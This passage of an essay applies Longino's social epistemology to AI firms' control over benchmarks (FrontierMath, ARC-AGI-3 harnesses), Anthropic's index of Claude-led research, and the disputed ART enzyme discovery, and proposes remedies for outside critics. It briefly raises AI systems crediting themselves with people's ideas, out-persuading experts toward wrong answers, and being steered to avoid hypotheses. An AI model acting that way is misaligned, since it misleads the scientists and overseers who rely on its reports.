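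Epoch deserves credit for publicly reporting the errors and keeping the first version available. But mathematicians who could not see the problems could object only to the general design of the test and could not find these errors themselves. Correcting any particular problem depended on Epoch or someone it had given access.

### Two scores for one model

The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 was partly about what a test should measure. The ARC Prize Foundation designed the test to put a model into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Software called a harness connects the model to the game and determines what information the model can retain between moves.

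In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), two of the company's staff objected to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When they kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long records, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

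ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways. In its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the developer designed for the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that are not fully public:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
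|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than it did in its best result on the Standard harness.

Lari's distinction helps explain the disagreement. OpenAI seemed to be criticizing the method, saying that the harness measured ability badly, but the two organizations also differed about the goal. ARC Prize wanted to compare models under identical conditions, while OpenAI wanted tests to match the way people use its products. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels each with its harness, so neither side had to give up its goal. ARC Prize did not say whether OpenAI's complaint prompted the change.

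The labels were soon dropped. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the 99.9 per cent figure. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness, and TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8 per cent. That is still a huge improvement, but leaves Astra well short of a perfect score.

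### Anthropic's index

Anthropic's index of how much of its research Claude leads is much harder to contest than any of these tests. Outsiders can object to the definition of "leads", but they cannot work out how much a different definition would change August's figure of 26 per cent without access to the cases behind it.

The definition of "led" could greatly change Claude's reported share of the work. Suppose the models rate 1,000 pieces of work. Claude plainly led 100 of them, and in another 160 it proposed a plan that a researcher changed and then approved. Counting both groups gives a share of 26 per cent, while counting only the first gives 10 per cent. If there were only a few cases of either kind in February, both definitions would show a steep rise since then. An outsider could reasonably believe that Claude's share had grown quickly without knowing whether it was now a tenth or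 a quarter.

Having Claude rate Claude's work adds the risk that the model credits itself with a person's idea. Using human raters or a competitor's model instead would reduce that risk but would not settle what "leads" should mean. Anthropic controls both the definition and the evidence a critic would need to argue for a different one.

### Where the four views part

An externalist wants test scores to be accurate and does not mind if the problems are secret. The errors in FrontierMath are a problem for this position, because the test looked authoritative while more than 40 per cent of its problems needed correction or removal. The externalist can fairly reply that Epoch found the errors through its own review, without public criticism, but this reply does not cover tests whose makers never review them.

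People who see AI systems as tools will ask what each score is for, as ARC Prize did when it separated its two harnesses. Koskinen's worry about opacity applies most clearly to the Provider Adapter, which carries over reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read. ARC Prize can still answer for how it ran and scored the games, as Ortmann asks testers to do.

The audits support the view that AI systems can take part in criticism. At OpenAI and Epoch, AI systems helped find faults in standards that people had approved, though people reviewed what the systems flagged. AI systems have a larger role in Anthropic's index, where they apply the standard to their own work, but outsiders can check this case the least.

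### What owners would have to disclose

Hullman proposes that developers of AI review tools should, at minimum, state what the tool's signal is supposed to reveal, how it will affect the decision, and which assumption connects the two. They should also describe when the signal would fail, how reviewers might misread it, and how authors might adapt to it. The connecting assumption is a background assumption in Longino's sense, and writing it down gives critics a specific claim to challenge.

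The same list would suit tests of AI systems, with a few additions. Testers should publish the settings, the results of every run, and any money or help they received from an owner. They should also say who can change the standard, and publish the objections they received and their replies. Disclosure alone would meet only half of Longino's condition, which also requires some way to revise the standard.

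Publishing the problems would let future models train on them. Testers could release problems once they stop using them, and have independent specialists check the current ones in confidence. They could also use unsolved problems, which have no answers to leak. Epoch AI gives models open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with one attempt at each and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. For solutions from its own attempts, it links to the Lean proof and the full transcript if these are public, so critics can examine them in detail. Unsolved problems work as tests only where people can recognise a correct answer, which is often difficult outside mathematics.

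Anthropic could publish a definition of "leads" for its index, with borderline examples, and give outside raters a random sample of cases with confidential details removed. In the invented example, a sample of 200 would contain about 52 cases that the company's models had classified as led by Claude. The raters would find that Claude had plainly led about 20 of these, and that whether it had led the other 32 depended on the definition.

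## Tempered equality when owners control the strongest systems

Anthropic alone decides whether outside raters see the cases behind its index. Longino's fourth condition, tempered equality of intellectual authority, is meant to keep those with that kind of power from using it to decide whose objections are taken seriously.

In a 1990 passage that Hicks quotes, Longino wants to disqualify communities in which some assumptions dominate "by virtue of the political power of its adherents". Her 1996 essay adds economic power, and in a 2002 line that Miller and Pinto quote, she writes that "social position or economic power" should not determine whom a community takes seriously. The addition matters because AI companies' power over science is mostly economic. A company could violate the condition without silencing anyone if a field accepted the company's results because nobody else could afford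 to check them.

Longino also argued in 2002 that equality should be tempered because people differ in intellectual capacity, through both natural endowment and opportunity. Hicks sees some tension between this argument and Longino's earlier concern with domination. If greater capacity justifies greater authority, an AI system that surpassed everyone could be given nearly all the authority, and its owner would benefit.

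### Pernicious diversity

Longino did not limit her demand for dissenting voices to groups that had suffered exclusion. In 2011 Hicks pointed out that a scientific community would then seem obliged to cultivate racist and sexist scientists, and used Nazi race science as the example. Hicks now calls this the problem of pernicious diversity.

The usual reply relies on uptake. Philosophers such as Kirstin Borgerson argue that racist and sexist scientists have failed to answer their critics, so they have lost their claim to be heard. But researchers who explain racial disparities by innate differences say their opponents are the ones who ignore criticism, and complain that mainstream journals treat their work as taboo. Hicks thinks the complaint is false, since mainstream journals have regularly published such work, but proving this would raise the same disputes over method as measuring uptake.

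Hicks rejects the reply mainly on ethical grounds. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, Hicks holds that the reasons people give for an action express their attitudes. Excluding a Nazi scientist for poor uptake of criticism implies that he would be welcome if he answered his referees conscientiously. Hicks thinks the scientist's moral views are reason enough to marginalise him. In practice this would mean demanding stronger arguments before funding, publishing or honouring racist research, in proportion to the harm it could foreseeably do, but not necessarily banning it.

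This seems right about Nazis, but it makes membership of a scientific community depend on a contested moral judgement. Hicks accepts this, arguing that nobody can both stay neutral between values and rule out racist science. Rolin answers the problem differently, arguing that racist ideologies deny people intellectual authority because of who they are, so tempered equality already excludes them. A referee of Hicks's paper suggested that Longino describes only what makes a community objective, and that a community may rightly accept less objectivity to prevent harm. Longino advised in 2004 that people who object to a theory's social consequences should develop a rival with equally good evidence. Her example is Claude Steele's theory that anxiety about performance explains racial gaps in test scores. Her advice gives critics a way to oppose a theory, but it doesn't settle how a journal should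 treat the person who proposed it.

Under Hicks's proposal, funders, journals and professional societies would set the burden of proof, and their members could argue about it. The owner of an AI system could set it alone, by training the system to refuse certain hypotheses or examine them more harshly. Refusing to produce race science may well be the right decision, but a company could use the same control to steer its system away from hypotheses that threatened its business, and scientists using the system might not notice.

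### Freedman's objection

Longino calls the exclusion of women and minorities from science both a social injustice and "a cognitive failing". Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, thinks the charge of cognitive failing needs an argument that Longino doesn't supply. If a claim is objective because it has survived criticism from many points of view, objectivity amounts to agreement within a diverse group, and diverse groups can agree on falsehoods. Longino answers that the world eventually corrects bad standards, since reading tea leaves won't cure hunger. Freedman replies that Longino assumes this without showing it.

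Freedman still wants scientific communities to be diverse, but for the political reason that their work will then serve a wider range of human needs. She thinks this also settles which kinds of diversity matter. A community should include the people who benefit from research and those who bear its burdens, but it need not, for example, balance its members' heights.

Freedman is right that diversity doesn't guarantee truth, but it can still have epistemic value, just as a medical test can be worth having even though it misses some cases. Freedman grants that a larger and more diverse group is more likely to include somebody who spots an unwarranted assumption, and that is a reason to want such a group if the aim is knowledge.

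The political reason remains important, partly because rules about who may contribute to knowledge also distribute power. *Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge* (Sample, 2023) makes this argument about Longino's account, which Sample thinks relies on a form of political liberalism. One of his examples is Robert Boyle, who based knowledge of nature on publicly performed experiments in seventeenth-century England. Boyle's method settled how to test a claim, but it also denied authority to people who rejected experiment, such as Thomas Hobbes. A rule about who may check an AI system's results would likewise need a political defence as well as evidence that it catches errors. The political reason would still hold if AI systems became better than any group of people at spotting assumptions.

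### What a less able critic can contribute

If tempered equality meant that standing followed ability, specialists would have little standing left in a field where an AI system outperformed them all. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, they would keep their claim to be heard as long as they responded to the answers they got.

Specialists ignore most amateurs partly because hearing everyone takes time. A very able AI system would make it cheaper to check their objections. If each check cost a dollar, 10,000 would cost $10,000, and even if only ten objections were sound, each sound one would have cost $1,000 to find. People would still need to examine some of the objections the system rejected, because it might rely on the same assumption a critic was challenging.

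Some critics know things that specialists don't. Miller and Pinto say that after the Chernobyl accident, radiation experts dismissed what sheep farmers knew about the local soil and where their animals grazed, and that entomologists dismissed beekeepers' claims about what pesticides did to their colonies. The farmers' and beekeepers' trials had looser controls than scientific experiments, but Miller and Pinto think such trials give more reliable knowledge of what works locally. An AI system trained on every published paper would lack this knowledge if nobody had written it down.

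People can also question the aims of research they couldn't carry out themselves. A cancer patient might tell the designers of a drug-discovery system that she would rather have milder side effects than two more months of life. The system could predict from surveys what most patients want, but she could object that the surveys didn't include that choice.

Exposing an assumption may take even less expertise. Miller and Pinto write that the psychologist Jean Piaget based his supposedly universal model of children's development on observations of his own three children. A parent from another culture could point out that her children developed differently without knowing more psychology than Piaget. Hundreds of AI reviewers that shared Piaget's assumption might all miss the difference.

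Miller and Pinto doubt that anyone can define relevant expertise without favouring people who already have power. They would instead include three groups as equals: experts with credentials, people with practical experience, and people with a stake in the result. Patients, for example, would help psychiatrists write the manual that defines mental disorders. Miller and Pinto would be wary of groups that only pretend to represent the public, such as patient organisations that are fronts for drug companies.

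They also object to treating farmers as mere informants whose contributions scientists must validate. The objection is fair if farmers have no chance to check the scientists in return, or if, as Eigi warns, experts steer a public consultation towards results they have already chosen. It goes too far if it means that nobody should check what farmers report, since farmers can be wrong about their own land.

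### Persuasion is not authority

An AI system could also defeat its critics by being more persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

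For Longino, authority has to come from the content of someone's arguments and how they answer objections. Winning an argument or a donation doesn't show that the winner was right. Competitive debaters usually defend the side the organisers assign them, so a win is better evidence of the debater's skill than of the side's merits. Persuasive success can still reflect good arguments, because a system may persuade people by telling them relevant facts they didn't know.

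A field could test whether a system can persuade specialists of wrong answers as well as right ones by having it argue with them about questions whose answers only the testers know. For example, in two similar groups of 100 specialists, 60 in each group might start with the right answer. If the system argued for the right answer in one group, the number might rise to 80. If it argued for a wrong answer in the other, the number might fall to 40. Since the system would have moved 20 people in either direction, specialists should not treat a change of mind after talking to it as evidence of the truth.

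A company that owns one of the strongest AI systems could use it to defend its own results. A critic with a sound objection might then lose the argument in public, and the field's agreement would reflect the persuasive power the company could afford. Written exchanges with time to check the evidence would help. Giving the critic an equally capable system would also help, though someone other than the critic may own it.

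### What owners have that critics lack

Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025. Not all of that pays for AI, but no university has anything comparable. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest AI data center in operation in September, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts.

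A critic can check one result without a data centre of that size, but she may need the model that produced it. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts came from a model it had not released. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. Withholding a dangerous model may be the right choice, but if its owner publishes scientific results from it, critics have to judge them without testing the model.

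Owners also have the records of what data they trained a system on, what instructions they gave it and how many attempts failed before one succeeded. A critic who doubts a company's account of a discovery may need all three.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that the agents narrowed these to 3,500 and then to the 20 most promising.

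One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It said its scientists had given only high-level direction and had run the laboratory experiments.

Outside scientists found the work interesting but preliminary. Nobody had established what ART does, and the results had appeared only as a preprint without peer review. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, told CNN that the results did not demonstrate gene editing. Shares in gene-editing companies still fell soon after the announcement.

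Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that they had regularly used Claude for three of those years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings about the enzymes with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its molecular biology team could not access them.

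Who found ART first is a separate question from whether Claude found it independently. Mestre's group had not published, so Anthropic's statement about published work is compatible with his account. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic accepts that earlier research had identified the reverse transcriptase itself, but claims credit for recognising the pattern beside it. Mestre says his group had made that discovery too, more than a year earlier. He also says, in The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, that his group used the same data from a 2022 experiment that Anthropic says the AI found for itself. Dated drafts and analyses could settle who was first, and Mestre can release those himself.

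Mestre can't settle whether Claude worked independently, because Anthropic holds the training data and the full record of the search. The Irish Times notes that the company's scientists did not describe their exact prompts. In October NDTV found no established evidence that Anthropic had used Mestre's work. Independent discovery is plausible, since other researchers were looking for such systems, and Amodei said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct one. But unless Anthropic opens its records, outsiders have to take its word, as they do Mestre's until he publishes.

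According to The Insider, Mestre has since begun winding down his projects with Claude and said he would move to other companies' models. Changing suppliers may protect his future work, but it won't help him find out what happened to the drafts he had already shared. Mathematicians raised similar concerns about OpenAI. According to The Irish Times, when OpenAI researchers claimed to have solved a long-standing problem, a leading mathematician said he had been using the company's AI to work on it for some time.

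### Three remedies

Open-weight models, publicly funded computing and outside evaluators inside companies would each give critics something they lack. In the enzyme dispute, these remedies would allow different checks:

| What a critic could do | Open-weight model | Public computing | Evaluator inside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search with some model | Yes, with enough computing | Yes, with a suitable model | Yes |
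| Test the model that found ART | No | Only if it is available to outsiders | Yes |
| Look for Mestre's drafts in the training data | No | No | If Anthropic allows it |
| Publish without Anthropic's consent | Yes | Yes | Depends on the agreement |

Anyone can download an open-weight model, keep the same version for years and retrain it, whereas outsiders can't retrain a closed one. But the best open models are weaker. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, while SiliconANGLE reported that Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The gap probably matters less for checking than for discovery, because examining 20 candidate enzymes is easier than picking them out of 200,000.

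An open model from another developer could also serve as a control if its training ended before Anthropic's announcement and Mestre had not shared his findings with its developer. If it picked out the same pattern, that would show an AI system could find ART without his drafts. If it didn't, the model might just be too weak. Neither result would show what Anthropic had trained Claude on.

Publicly funded computing would let critics afford such tests. If all 950 agents ran for the full 21 hours, the search took 19,950 agent-hours. Epoch AI's spending limit for attempts at Erdős problems works out to about $4 an hour, and the budget Kirgis and colleagues gave each research agent works out to about $21 an hour. At those rates, repeating the search would cost between about $83,000 and $416,000. That is a lot for one laboratory, but a thousand such checks at the higher rate would cost less than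 0.1 per cent of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026.

A public fund would still have to decide which critics to support. A committee of established specialists might reject the beekeeper for the same reasons that entomologists ignored her. The fund could instead reserve some of its computing for a lottery among proposals that met a basic standard. It should also avoid renting all its computing from the companies it wants to check, since they could refuse to supply it.

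Only an evaluator with inside access could look for Mestre's drafts in the training data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work within the company, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to do the same. These pledges were about safer AI development, so checking scientific claims might need a wider agreement. The evaluators would also need the right to publish unwelcome findings and funding that the company could not withdraw. Otherwise the company would still control which criticism reached other scientists.

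A trial could show whether the remedies are enough. An independent body would choose 60 scientific claims that AI companies had made and laboratories were about to test. One team of critics would see only what the companies had published. A second would also get open models and public computing, and a third would work inside the companies. When the laboratory results arrived, the organisers would count how many false claims each team had identified and how many sound ones it had rejected.

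Suppose 12 claims turn out to be false, and the first team catches 3 of them, the second 7 and the third 11, with few false alarms. Open models and computing would have helped a great deal, but critics would still have needed the owners' permission to find at least four of the errors. If the second team also caught 11, inside access would matter much less for claims of this kind. The organisers should also record which objections the companies tried to keep private and which led to corrections. To check the evaluators' independence, the companies could appoint half of the inside team and their critics the other half, and the two halves could assess the same claims separately.
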